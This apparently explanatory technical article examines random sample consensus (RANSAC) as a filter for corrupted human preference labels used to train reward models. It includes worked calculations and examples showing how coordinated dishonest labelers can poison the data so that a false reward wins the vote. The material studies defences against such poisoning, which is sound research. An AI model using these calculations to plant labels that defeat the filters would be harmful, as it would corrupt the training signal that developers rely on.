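# Filtering corrupted preference labels by random sample consensus, and when coordinated labelers defeat it

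## Preference labels, reward models and the RANSAC procedure

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two outputs is better, then use its scores to train the AI system further. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the judgements are mistaken, and people with an agenda can deliberately submit false ones.

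Random sample consensus (RANSAC) is a 1981 method from computer vision for fitting a model to data that contain gross errors. It fits candidate models to very small random subsets of the data, counts how many data points agree with each candidate, and keeps the one with the most agreement. Points that disagree with that model are classed as errors. Applied to human judgements, RANSAC would find the scoring that the most judgements support and set aside those that contradict it. This can fail because mistaken or dishonest people sometimes agree with each other.

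### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

In a comparison, a labeler judges which of two outputs is the better response to a given text, the prompt. The labeler is a person or an AI model standing in for one, and the recorded judgement is the preference label. Developers often buy comparisons from specialised vendors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical contract, in which buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first batches serve largely for calibration.

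*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection at Nvidia, with more than 6,400 labelers and a finished dataset of over 40,000 pairs. Three to five labelers judged each pair independently. They chose among six grades, from "much better" for the first output to "much better" for the second, or declared neither output valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team dropped every pair that any labeler had called invalid. For the rest, it averaged the three grades closest to one another, or dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This is a small consensus filter, because it leaves a grade far from the others out of the average. But it needs several labels for every pair and checks each pair separately, whereas RANSAC would use a model that scores all the pairs to pool agreement across them.

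That model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number. Training commonly ignores how strong a preference was and keeps only its direction. To connect scores with labels, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that A beats B with a probability that rises with the difference of their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

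Here r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. With a gap of 3 the chance would be 95%, and with no gap it would be 50%.

During training, the labels are known and the scores are not, so the procedure adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. Each label pulls on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite label, which is 0.27 for a label favouring A and 0.73 for one favouring B. The surprising label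 therefore pulls almost three times as hard as the expected one. This is useful when the surprising label is informative, but it also means that a surprising label does more damage if someone planted it.

A pair with many labels shows the damage directly. If seven out of ten labelers prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. Three planted labels for B make it seven against six, and the gap shrinks to 0.15. (These are illustrative calculations from the formula; a real reward model also shares information between pairs, so a single pair rarely decides its own score.)

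### How a label can be wrong

For a method that counts agreement, the cause of an error matters less than whether other errors favour the same outputs. Accidental errors, such as a tired labeler clicking the wrong button, do the least harm because they favour no particular output and largely cancel out with enough data.

Ambiguity causes errors in more predictable places, because small accidents of attention decide the label when two outputs are almost equally good. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulation in which a label flips more often the closer the true scores are. In the extreme case, the labeler has no preference and gives an answer because the form requires one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers "non-attitudes", a term from survey research.

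A misread guideline is worse, since the labeler repeats the mistake. In an example from Bukharin and colleagues, an untrained labeler may prefer that a household robot finish a chore the quickest way, even though this risks breaking things. "Helpful" may mean informative to one labeler and emotionally supportive to another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a labeler who always reads the word in the same unintended way will give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so consistency checks miss the problem.

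Some biases affect many labelers at once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent answers that are wrong, and adds that labelers' standards can drift over time. Working conditions may have a similar effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that labelers under the same sustained strain shift their preferences in the same direction. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but do not measure the effect. These are all correlated errors, which tend to occur together because of a shared bias, instruction or tool, without anyone planning them.

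A labeler with a political or commercial motive can also deliberately mark the worse output as better. Bukharin and colleagues imagine people doing this with hate speech in the training data of a content moderation system. A coalition is a group of labelers who coordinate their answers to favour one false reward, and q is its share of the labels on the pairs in question.

None of this covers labelers who disagree because they want different things. Few people would call a preference for short answers an error, for example. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair and found that labelers disagreed on more than 30% of the pairs. In the samples of these cases they read, over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, technical complexity, or a prompt that could be read in two ways.

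Whether a dissenting label counts as an error depends on the labelers' role. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the system designers' judgement to new cases, in which case the designers can overrule a label they dislike. They may supply evidence about some fact, in which case a label can be false. Or they may speak with some authority for the population they come from, which makes a minority label a legitimate vote. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) leans towards the third role, since its 3,603 labelers in five countries were told to follow their own opinions and had no external rubric. Running an error filter over such data would remove minority opinions.

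The filter is meant to recover the target reward, which is the scoring that honest labels reflect on balance. The clean fraction, w, is the share of all labels that agree with the target reward. Even a dataset without slips, biases or liars has a clean fraction below one, because under the Bradley–Terry model honest labels sometimes favour the lower-scoring option. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, 27% of honest labels favour B. If every pair in a dataset had that gap and every labeler were honest, w would be 0.73. The honest error rate, ε, is the share of honest labelers' labels that disagree with the target reward, here 0.27. It includes slips, close calls and minority tastes, and agreement with the target reward alone cannot separate them.

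### RANSAC as published in 1981

*Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) presents a method developed at the research institute SRI International for a map-making problem, working out where a camera stood from its photograph of known landmarks. The software that located the landmarks in the photograph sometimes placed one slightly off, and these measurement errors average out. It also sometimes mistook one thing for another, causing gross errors that do not average out.

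Least squares, the standard technique, fits a model to all the data by minimizing the sum of squared deviations. A popular way to handle gross errors was to fit a model this way, delete the point farthest from it, and fit again. Fischler and Bolles showed that this can fail, using seven points, six close to a line and one far from it. The bad point pulled the first fit so far towards itself that a good point was farthest from it. After three deletions, all of good points, the bad point was still in the data. Training a reward model on all the labels and then deleting those it contradicts most can fail in the same way, because the corrupt labels have already influenced the model.

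RANSAC fits each model to as few data points as possible, so that some of the fits include no bad points.

1. Draw a minimal subset at random. This is the fewest data points that determine a model: two for a line, three for a circle. Its size is m.
2. Compute the model that these points determine.
3. Count the points in the whole dataset that lie within a set tolerance of the model. These points are the model's consensus set, and their number is its vote.
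4. If the vote reaches a threshold t, fit the model again to the entire consensus set, for example by least squares, and stop. Otherwise return to the first step.
5. If no draw has reached the threshold after a fixed number of attempts, use the model with the largest consensus set, or report failure.

The user has to choose the tolerance, the threshold and the number of draws. There must be enough draws to make at least one clean subset likely. Fischler and Bolles suggest measuring how far good points typically fall from a model and setting the tolerance one or two standard deviations above that. A common simplification is to drop the threshold, make all the draws, and refit on the largest consensus set.

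In an invented example with ten points, seven lie near the line y = x: (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9), (3, 3.2), (4, 3.9), (5, 5.1), (6, 5.8) and (7, 7.0). The other three, (1, 8), (8, 1) and (9, 3), are outliers. Least squares on all ten gives an almost horizontal line at a height of about 4, which passes within 0.5 of only one point. RANSAC instead draws pairs of points, with a vertical tolerance of 0.5.

| Points drawn | Line through them | Vote |
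|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9) and (8, 1) | y = 2.2 − 0.15x | 2 |
| (8, 1) and (9, 3) | y = 2x − 15 | 2 |
| (2, 1.9) and (6, 5.8) | y = 0.975x − 0.05 | 7 |

The first two lines have no support beyond the points that define them. The third is supported by all seven good points, and least squares on those seven gives y = 0.98x + 0.09, which is close to the line that generated the data and unaffected by the outliers. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 consist of two good points, so a few random draws will usually include one. Even a pair of good points can give a poor line. The good points at x = 1 and x = 2 are so close together that their small errors tilt the line, which then misses (7, 7.0) by 1.1. This is one reason to draw many pairs and to refit at the end.

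The procedure assumes that enough good points fit a single model, and that the bad points do not fit a different one in comparable numbers. In the example, no line through an outlier gets more than three votes. If all three outliers had fallen on one line, the procedure would still have selected the line through the good points, by seven votes to three. With eight outliers on one line, it would have selected theirs.

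Fischler and Bolles make the second assumption implicitly when they choose the threshold t. They write y for the probability that a given point lies within tolerance of a wrong model, and they want y^(t−m) to be very small because it is the chance that all the votes beyond the minimal subset are accidental. They concede that there is no general way to determine y, but consider it reasonable to assume that y is smaller than w. They calculate that if y is below one half, five extra votes give better than 95% protection (0.5^5 is about 3%). Raising y to a power treats the accidental agreements as independent of one another. Majority voting among labelers has the same weakness. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that it implicitly assumes the labelers are statistically independent and equally reliable.

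In geometry, it is usually safe to assume that outliers will not agree with one another, because a mistaken landmark can turn up almost anywhere in the picture, while the band around any one line is narrow. In a square ten units high, a band extending 0.5 units to either side of a line covers about a tenth of the height, so an outlier at a random height falls inside it about one time in ten. Five independent outliers would all fall inside it about once in 100,000 cases. An exception is a photograph of a building with two flat walls, where points on the second wall are outliers for the first but agree perfectly with one another, though not by anyone's design.

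### The question for preference labels

When RANSAC is applied to preference data, comparisons replace points and candidate rewards replace lines. A label counts as a vote for a candidate if the candidate gives the chosen output the higher score. The first assumption then requires a large enough fraction of clean labels that their support for the target reward is visible. The second assumption is already less secure, because a label has only two possible values and will often agree with a wrong candidate by chance. Correlated errors weaken it further, and a coalition tries to violate it. The questions are when the target reward still gets the most votes, and how large or clever a coalition must be to make its own reward win instead.

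As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of RANSAC in its textbook form on preference labels for reward models. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), the nearest thing to a survey of the alternatives, compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method averages the scores of eight reward models trained on the suspect dataset and treats the labels that fit those scores worst as unreliable. Another uses six publicly available reward models and rejects labels that the majority contradicts. Both resemble RANSAC in using models to judge labels, but neither fits its models to minimal subsets of the data or selects the model that agrees with the most labels.

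The case for or against the method therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, which comes from three sources. The first is calculation from the algorithm and the Bradley–Terry model, which is only as good as its assumptions. The second is the mathematics of ranking from paired comparisons, where researchers have long dealt with unreliable crowds. *Robust Statistical Ranking* (2014), for instance, combines estimating a global ranking with detecting outlying comparisons. The third is experiments with related filters, some of which need extra information that RANSAC does not. *CleanRM* (2026), for example, learns from noisy feedback using a few labels known to be clean. It also works with single outputs marked good or bad rather than with pairs.

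Bukharin and colleagues treat corrupt labels as rare outliers and prove that their method recovers the true reward and identifies the outliers, even when someone chose the corruptions on purpose. The proof requires the number of corrupt labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so that their share shrinks towards zero. It therefore does not cover a coalition that supplies a steady 10% of the labels.

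## Drawing a minimal subset of comparisons

The minimal subset for a line is two points. For a reward, its size depends on how many parameters the reward has and on whether labelers say only which output is better or also by how much. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the size of the subset.

### Graded comparisons

The procedure applies most directly when labelers record how much better one output is than another. *Robust Statistical Ranking* models such a label as the difference between the two items' true scores, plus noise. Only differences matter, so we can fix one item's score at zero, which leaves n − 1 unknown scores for n items. Each comparison supplies one equation, so n − 1 comparisons are enough if they link all the items. In a graph with items as nodes and comparisons as edges, such a set is a spanning tree, meaning that it connects every node and contains no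 loops.

In an invented example, four outputs have target scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0. Labelers compare all six pairs, and a dishonest labeler supplies the last label.

| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| A and B | A better by 2 |
| B and C | B better by 1 |
| C and D | C better by 1 |
| A and C | A better by 3 |
| A and D | A better by 4 |
| B and D | D better by 3 (planted) |

Suppose RANSAC draws the first three comparisons. With D fixed at zero, they give C = 1, B = 2 and A = 4. Each remaining comparison closes a loop, so it tests these scores. The A-C and A-D labels agree with them, but the B-D label does not, because the scores imply that B is better by 2. The candidate gets five votes out of six.

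There are 20 ways to choose three of the six comparisons. Four of them form a triangle that leaves one output unconnected, and the other 16 are spanning trees. The eight trees without the planted label get five votes each, while the eight that contain it get three or four.

For larger rankings, the software should construct spanning trees, because random sets of comparisons of the same size usually fail to connect all the items. With ten items there are 45 pairs, and only about 11% of the possible sets of nine pairs connect all ten. *Robust Statistical Ranking* notes that random pairs reliably connect n items only once their number exceeds the order of n log n. Random spanning trees have already been used this way in computer vision. *HARA* (2021), a paper on estimating camera orientations from measured rotations between pairs of cameras, describes an earlier method by Govindu that applies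 RANSAC to them.

Even a clean tree can give poor scores, because noise accumulates along it. If ten items form a chain, the estimated difference between the two ends is the sum of nine labels. If the noise in each label is independent and of equal size, the typical error of that sum is three times that of a single label. Noise accumulates less in trees where every item is close to a central one.

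A harder problem is that real grades are words, such as the "slightly better", "better" and "much better" used in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). These have to be turned into numbers before they can go into an equation, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) by default spaces them equally, as 1, 2 and 3. If A is much better than B, and B is much better than C, then A should beat C by 6, but the scale stops at 3. The margins around the loop are therefore inconsistent even though every labeler was honest. A tolerance wide enough to accept this would also accept many planted labels.

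Grades also introduce errors. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) warns that finer judgements carry more information but may lead raters to make more mistakes. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that using labelers' stated preference strength improved a reward model's benchmark accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It attributes this partly to noise in the stated strengths.

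Finally, many preference datasets contain just one pair of outputs per prompt. Such a dataset has no loops, so developers cannot check one label against others through a chain of score differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both outputs to answer the same prompt. Developers could therefore collect comparisons that link prompts, but they would have to plan for this before buying the labels.

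### Yes/no labels and linear rewards

To score outputs that nobody has compared, a reward has to use their features. The simplest is a linear reward, which multiplies each of d features by a weight and adds the results. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and brevity, with weights a and b. A labeler prefers an output that is 2 points more accurate than its rival and 1 point less brief. If the label is clean, 2a − b is positive, so b is less than 2a.

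*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes how a yes/no label restricts the possible weights to a half-space, by ruling out those on one side of a flat boundary. If another labeler prefers an output that is 2 points briefer and 1 point less accurate, b must also be more than a/2. Together the two labels allow any ratio of b to a between 0.5 and 2. Further yes/no labels can narrow the range, but no finite number of them reduces it to a single value. A graded label is more informative because it gives an equation instead of an inequality. In general, d independent graded comparisons determine d weights, up to a common factor that does not affect the ordering.

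With yes/no labels, RANSAC needs a rule for choosing one reward from the region that remains. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use a centre of the region. Another option is to average over all the weights not yet ruled out, as in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026).

The choice affects the vote. In the example, a central choice weights accuracy and brevity equally. Suppose the target reward has an accuracy weight of a = 1 and a brevity weight of b = 0.6. An output that is 3 points briefer and 2 points less accurate than its rival loses by 0.2 under the target reward but wins under equal weights. So the candidate drawn from two clean labels would reject a third clean label.

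Labels on close pairs locate the target reward most precisely, but honest labelers also contradict the target reward most often on these pairs. The label that sets the lower limit of 0.5 compares a pair whose scores differ by only 0.2 under the target reward, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that honest labelers would give the opposite answer 45% of the time. The label that sets the upper limit has a score gap of 1.4 and an error rate of 20%, but its limit is much further from the true ratio.

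Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate how many yes/no answers are needed to determine a complete ranking. In their model, n items have known positions in d dimensions, and people prefer items closer to an unknown ideal point. Linear rewards are a special case. About n^(2d) rankings are possible and each answer supplies at most one bit, so at least on the order of 2d log₂ n comparisons are needed. For 100 items in five dimensions, that is about 66.

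An algorithm can get near that number, on average, by choosing each question based on earlier answers. Random questions do far worse. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, 500 comparisons drawn at random from the 4,950 possible pairs have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of determining the whole ranking. Shi and Knox's method is also efficient because it chooses its questions, constructing comparisons that cut the remaining region roughly in half. RANSAC can't construct new comparisons because it has to draw from labels already collected.

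Random sample consensus does not need a complete ranking, only a candidate close enough to the target reward to agree with the same labels. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) shows that random comparisons shrink the set of possible rewards exponentially, assuming that they eliminate wrong rewards evenly. But rewards close to the target disagree with it on few comparisons, so they take the longest to eliminate. A subset of d yes/no labels is therefore an optimistic minimum, and a usable candidate may need several times as many.

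### Neural reward models

A full reward model has no useful minimal subset. The scoring layer in the standard design is linear, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, but developers usually train the language model along with it, adjusting millions or billions of parameters.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured by training them on random data, which contain no pattern to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for a different family of models. A yes/no label holds at most one bit, so even at the lower figure, a model with a billion parameters would have room for 800 million arbitrary labels, 20,000 times the roughly 40,000 in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 collection. This is a rough extrapolation, since storing random strings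 differs from scoring text, but the margin is very large.

Even the whole dataset therefore does not determine the network's parameters, so a small subset cannot either. Developers can still train a network on 50 labels, but its judgements on all other pairs will depend largely on what the language model learned beforehand and on the training settings. The network can also fit planted labels in the subset as easily as clean ones.

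### The number of draws

The cost of a larger subset follows from a short calculation. If a share w of the labels is clean, a random label is clean with probability w, and m independently drawn labels are all clean with probability w^m. A draw therefore includes at least one bad label with probability 1 − w^m, and k draws in a row all do so with probability (1 − w^m)^k. To have a probability p of at least one clean subset, this must be no larger than 1 − p. Solving for k gives

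k = log(1 − p) / log(1 − w^m)

rounded up to a whole number. For w = 0.8 and m = 2, 64% of draws are clean. Four draws all fail with probability 0.36⁴, or 1.7%, and five with probability 0.6%, so a 99% chance of success takes five draws. The table applies the formula to larger subsets, with p = 0.99 throughout.

| Subset size m | Chance of a clean subset, w = 0.8 | Draws, w = 0.8 | Draws, w = 0.7 |
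|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 33% | 12 | 26 |
| 10 | 11% | 41 | 161 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 398 | 5,770 |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | about 320,000 | about 260 million |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁶ |

At w = 0.8, once the subset is large enough, adding ten labels multiplies the number of draws by about nine. Computer vision mostly avoids this because its models are small. The largest subset in a similar table in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has eight points. The column for w = 0.7 is relevant even when all labelers are honest, because honest labels on pairs with a score gap of 1 have a clean fraction of 0.73.

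The number of draws that are feasible depends on how much computation each one takes. For a linear reward, the software can compute the features once and then test candidates quickly. With 100 features and 40,000 comparisons, counting the votes for 2 × 10¹⁰ candidates takes about 10¹⁷ multiplications, which is demanding but possible on modern hardware. Doubling the subset to 200 labels raises the number of draws to 10²⁰, which is too many to run. If every draw requires training a neural network, even 41 draws take a lot of computation. RANSAC therefore suits rankings of a few dozen items and rewards with a few dozen features, but does not extend to full reward models.

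For small datasets, w^m slightly overestimates the probability that a subset is all clean. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, point out that each clean label drawn lowers the share of clean labels among those left to draw. The exact probability is the number of all-clean subsets divided by the number of all subsets. With 50 comparisons, 40 of them clean, a subset of ten is all clean 8.3% of the time, compared with the 10.7% given by w^m. The required number of draws therefore rises from 41 to 54.

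Schönberger and colleagues tested the correction by fitting ellipses to 100 simulated points, using subsets of five. When only 20% of the points were good, the exact rule required 49% more draws and recovered about 6% more ellipses. The difference disappears when the dataset is much larger than the subset, as it usually is for preference data. A larger concern with preference data is that the formula assumes errors are independent, so it doesn't account for correlated errors.

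### Ways to reduce the cost

One option is to freeze the language model's parameters and fit only a linear reward on top. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results with a linear layer on a frozen model of images and text. It also cautions that higher accuracy on preference pairs does not necessarily make a reward better at picking the best of several outputs.

Freezing alone does not make the subset small. The model in *Learning What Matters* (2026) has an internal state of 3,584 numbers, which its reward layer uses to predict scores on 21 named dimensions of quality. With one label per feature and w = 0.8, RANSAC would need about 500 draws if the features were the 21 dimensions, and about 10³⁴⁸ if they were the full internal state.

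Another way to reduce the number of weights is to describe each user's reward as a weighted mix of a few base reward functions, as in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). But *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that single best estimates of such weights are unreliable. A RANSAC candidate is also a single best estimate, made from very few labels.

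A small set of features also limits which rewards the filter can find. If labelers value humour and no feature measures it, labels based on humour look like errors. If developers train the features on the same suspect labels, a coalition's false reward may also shape the features before RANSAC draws any comparisons.

Guided sampling keeps the subset size the same but draws more often from labels that are probably clean. PROSAC, a RANSAC variant used in computer vision, does this with a ranking of the data points by quality. For preference labels, an existing reward model could supply the ranking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses its current best reward model for a related purpose. It accepts labels without further checks when the model predicts the same preference with enough confidence, and sends the rest to language models for a new judgement.

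If guidance raises the clean fraction among the drawn labels from 0.8 to 0.95, a subset of 50 needs 58 draws instead of 320,000. But the procedure then depends on the guide. A guide trained on a coalition's labels would favour those labels in the draw, and a biased guide would rarely lead to a candidate that contradicts its bias. The procedure still counts how many labels in the full dataset agree with each candidate, but it can only choose among the candidates it has drawn.

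The remaining option is to use larger subsets and give up on finding a clean one. Debnath, Banerjee and Namboodiri did this in *Adapting RANSAC SVM to Detect Outliers for Robust Classification*, using images with 4,096 features from a pretrained network and flipping 20% of the labels. They fitted each classifier to a random fifth of the training data, choosing from the possible boundaries the one with the widest margin while allowing some misclassified examples. Accuracy fell as the subsets grew, and with 80% of the data it was close to that of a single classifier trained on everything. Practically all of these subsets contain wrong labels, so such filters rely on the clean labels to outweigh the wrong ones during fitting, which RANSAC uses minimal subsets to avoid.

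### A clean subset can still lose the vote

The probability p in the formula is only the chance of drawing at least one clean subset. *USACv20* (2021) notes that the original stopping rule assumes good data points are free of noise, so that any clean subset gives a good model. Close pairs and tie-breaking rules undermine this assumption for preference labels. PROSAC adds a check that the winning candidate's support is unlikely to be accidental, but a coalition's false reward can pass this check because its support is not accidental.

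The four-output example shows how a clean candidate can lose. Suppose the dishonest labeler also replaces the label for A and D with "D better by 1", leaving four of the six labels clean. Three of the 16 spanning trees contain only clean labels, so 23 draws give a 99% chance of finding one. A clean tree yields the target scores, which now get four votes, but the false scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 5 get five, from the two planted labels and the three honest labels that do not involve D. Half of the 16 trees produce these false scores, so RANSAC will almost certainly draw one of them and rank D first, and more draws would not change the result.

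## Counting the votes for a candidate reward

RANSAC counts a vote for a candidate reward whenever the candidate scores the chosen output higher than the other. With yes/no labels, the size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter. A tie should not count as a vote, because otherwise a candidate that scored every output the same would agree with every label. A tolerance like the one used in fitting lines would cause a similar problem, since shrinking all of a candidate's scores enough would bring every gap within the tolerance.

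### Agreement by chance

Labelers who misjudge the same pair always agree with each other, because a comparison has only one wrong answer. Mistaken landmarks in a photograph, by contrast, are usually in different places.

Wrong candidates also get many votes. A reward unrelated to quality, which in effect tosses a coin for each pair, agrees with any given label half the time, whether the label is right or wrong. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, it gets about 5,000 votes, typically give or take 50. The target reward gets only about 6,000 if the honest error rate ε is 0.4 and there is no coalition.

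The vote threshold of Fischler and Bolles assumes that y, the probability that a point agrees with a wrong model, is below one half. But y is one half for an unrelated reward and higher for a reward that resembles the target, so five extra votes do not show that a candidate is correct. A threshold of 5,200 votes out of 10,000 would exclude almost all unrelated rewards but admit many mediocre ones.

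### Disputed pairs and the vote margin

Voting can still work, because wrong labels that agree with each other on one pair need not support the same reward across many pairs. Suppose a dataset has ten labels, three of them wrong, and a rival reward gives the same answer as the target reward on seven of the ten pairs. Two of the wrong labels fall on those seven pairs, so they match neither reward. The third falls on one of the three disputed pairs, where the two rewards give opposite answers, so it counts for the rival. The target reward gets seven votes and the rival gets six.

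In general, let the two rewards agree on a share a of N pairs, with one label per pair. That leaves M = N(1 − a) disputed pairs, and each label on them votes for exactly one of the two rewards. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the target reward can expect M(1 − ε) of these votes and the rival Mε. As a share of all N votes, the expected lead is

(1 − a)(1 − 2ε)

which is positive whenever ε is below one half.

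RANSAC rarely draws the target reward itself, but votes can still rank, on average, the approximations it draws. A candidate that agrees with the target reward on a share a of the pairs has an expected vote of N(ε + a(1 − 2ε)). With 10,000 pairs and ε = 0.4, this is 4,000 + 2,000a, so each additional percentage point of agreement with the target adds 20 expected votes.

Chance can upset that order. The rival draws level or wins if at least half of the labels on the disputed pairs are wrong. If errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, limits the probability of this to at most

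exp(−2M(1/2 − ε)²)

The table applies the formula to 10,000 comparisons with ε = 0.4. The last column gives the exact probability from the binomial distribution. All figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured in experiments.

| Agreement with the target, a | Disputed pairs | Expected lead in votes | Upper bound on the chance of failure | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unrelated) | 5,000 | 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴³ | below 10⁻⁴⁵ |
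| 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.95 | 500 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.000004 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The hardest rewards to distinguish from the target are therefore those that closely resemble it. An unrelated reward gets thousands of votes by chance but almost never wins, whereas a reward that differs from the target on 1% of the pairs sometimes does.

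The error rate matters as much as the number of disputed pairs. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 26 disputed pairs if ε is 0.2, about 230 if it is 0.4 and about 920 if it is 0.45. Here ε is the error rate on the disputed pairs, which can be well above the dataset's average because a close rival mostly reverses near-ties, where honest labels are least reliable. With 100 disputed pairs and an error rate of 45%, the rival ties or wins 18% of the time.

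Losing to such a rival often does little harm, since the winning reward misjudges only a few near-ties. But the vote count doesn't show which pairs a candidate gets wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 comparisons concern drug doses, a reward that is wrong about all of these and right about everything else gets, on average, only 20 fewer votes than the target. If no comparisons concern drug doses, the two rewards get identical votes.

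The more candidates RANSAC compares, the more likely it is that at least one rival beats the target by chance. That probability is at most the sum of the rivals' individual probabilities. For 398 rivals with 500 disputed pairs each, the bounds on those probabilities sum to 1.8%. For 320,000 rivals with 500 pairs each, the sum exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, but about 860 disputed pairs per rival would reduce it to 1%. The required number of disputed pairs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

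A candidate usually agrees with the labels in its own minimal subset, because RANSAC fitted it to them. With ε = 0.4, a subset of 20 labels contains about eight wrong ones, which give the candidate about eight extra votes over the target reward. That is a large part of the expected lead of 20 over a close rival. Developers can remove this advantage by comparing two candidates only on labels outside both of their subsets.

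Counting votes relies on labelers making errors independently. A shared bias or a coalition can push the error rate on particular disputed pairs above one half, and more labels then make the wrong result more certain.

### Hypothesis space batch cutting

The closest published method that counts votes this way comes from robotics. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train reward models for simulated robots on comparisons between two recorded movements. They start from the hypothesis space, which contains every possible setting of the reward model's parameters. Each label divides this space into rewards that are consistent with it and rewards that are not, and a "cut" discards the inconsistent ones.

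The labels arrive in batches, usually of ten. For each reward in the space, a voting function counts how many labels in the batch agree with it. This is RANSAC's vote, restricted to one batch. Xie and colleagues prove that under the strictest rule, which keeps only rewards with all ten votes, a single false label would permanently eliminate the true reward, because later batches never restore a reward that an earlier one removed.

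The method therefore uses a conservativeness level, γ, which is the largest share of false labels the user expects in any batch. For a batch of n labels, it keeps every reward with at least (1 − γ)n votes, rounded down. With n = 10 and γ = 0.2, a reward needs eight votes. If at most two labels in the batch are false, the true reward agrees with at least eight labels and is kept. This argument is the full proof of the method's guarantee, and it holds whatever caused the false labels.

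Even with this guarantee, false rewards can survive along with the true one. The paper also proves a limit on how many labels the method needs to reach a given accuracy, but the proof assumes every label is true.

Choosing γ is difficult because the limit applies to each batch separately. If labels are false independently with 20% probability, about a third of batches of ten will contain three or more false labels, and any one of these batches eliminates the true reward when γ is 0.2. The true reward then has practically no chance of surviving 80 batches. A higher γ protects it but also allows more agreement by chance. An unrelated reward gets eight or more votes out of ten 5% of the time, seven or more 17% of the time, and five or more 62% of the time. (These percentages are again calculated from the binomial distribution.) Larger batches reduce this tradeoff because the share of false labels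 varies less from one batch to the next.

### Searching for well-supported rewards

Hypothesis space batch cutting maintains 16 neural networks as candidates and adjusts their parameters to increase their votes, rather than drawing minimal subsets as RANSAC does. It therefore avoids the exponential number of draws needed to find a clean subset, and can handle networks with more than 130,000 parameters.

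A raw vote count does not work for this kind of search because it does not change when a parameter moves slightly. Xie and colleagues replace each yes/no vote with a smooth curve that rises from zero to one as the candidate's score gap moves in the label's favour. After the adjustment, they apply the exact voting rule, delete the networks that fail it, and replace them with slightly altered copies of those that pass.

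The smooth curve changes how much influence a label has when it contradicts the network's scores. With a score gap of 1, such a label has a pull of 0.73 in ordinary Bradley–Terry training, while a label that agrees with the scores has a pull of 0.27. With a smoothed vote on the same scale, both have a pull of 0.20. If the gap grows to 3, the contradicting label's pull rises to 0.95 in ordinary training but falls to 0.05 with smoothed votes, so labels that strongly disagree with the network have little influence. Once a batch has supplied enough votes, a second smooth curve weakens the pull of all its labels, so the search gains little by fitting the remaining ones.

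This matters because networks of that size could probably fit the false labels too. RANSAC limits the influence of bad labels by fitting some of its candidates to clean data alone, whereas batch cutting uses every label in the fitting and relies on the shape of the curve to limit the damage. RANSAC then keeps the single candidate with the most votes, while batch cutting averages the scores of the rewards that pass the threshold.

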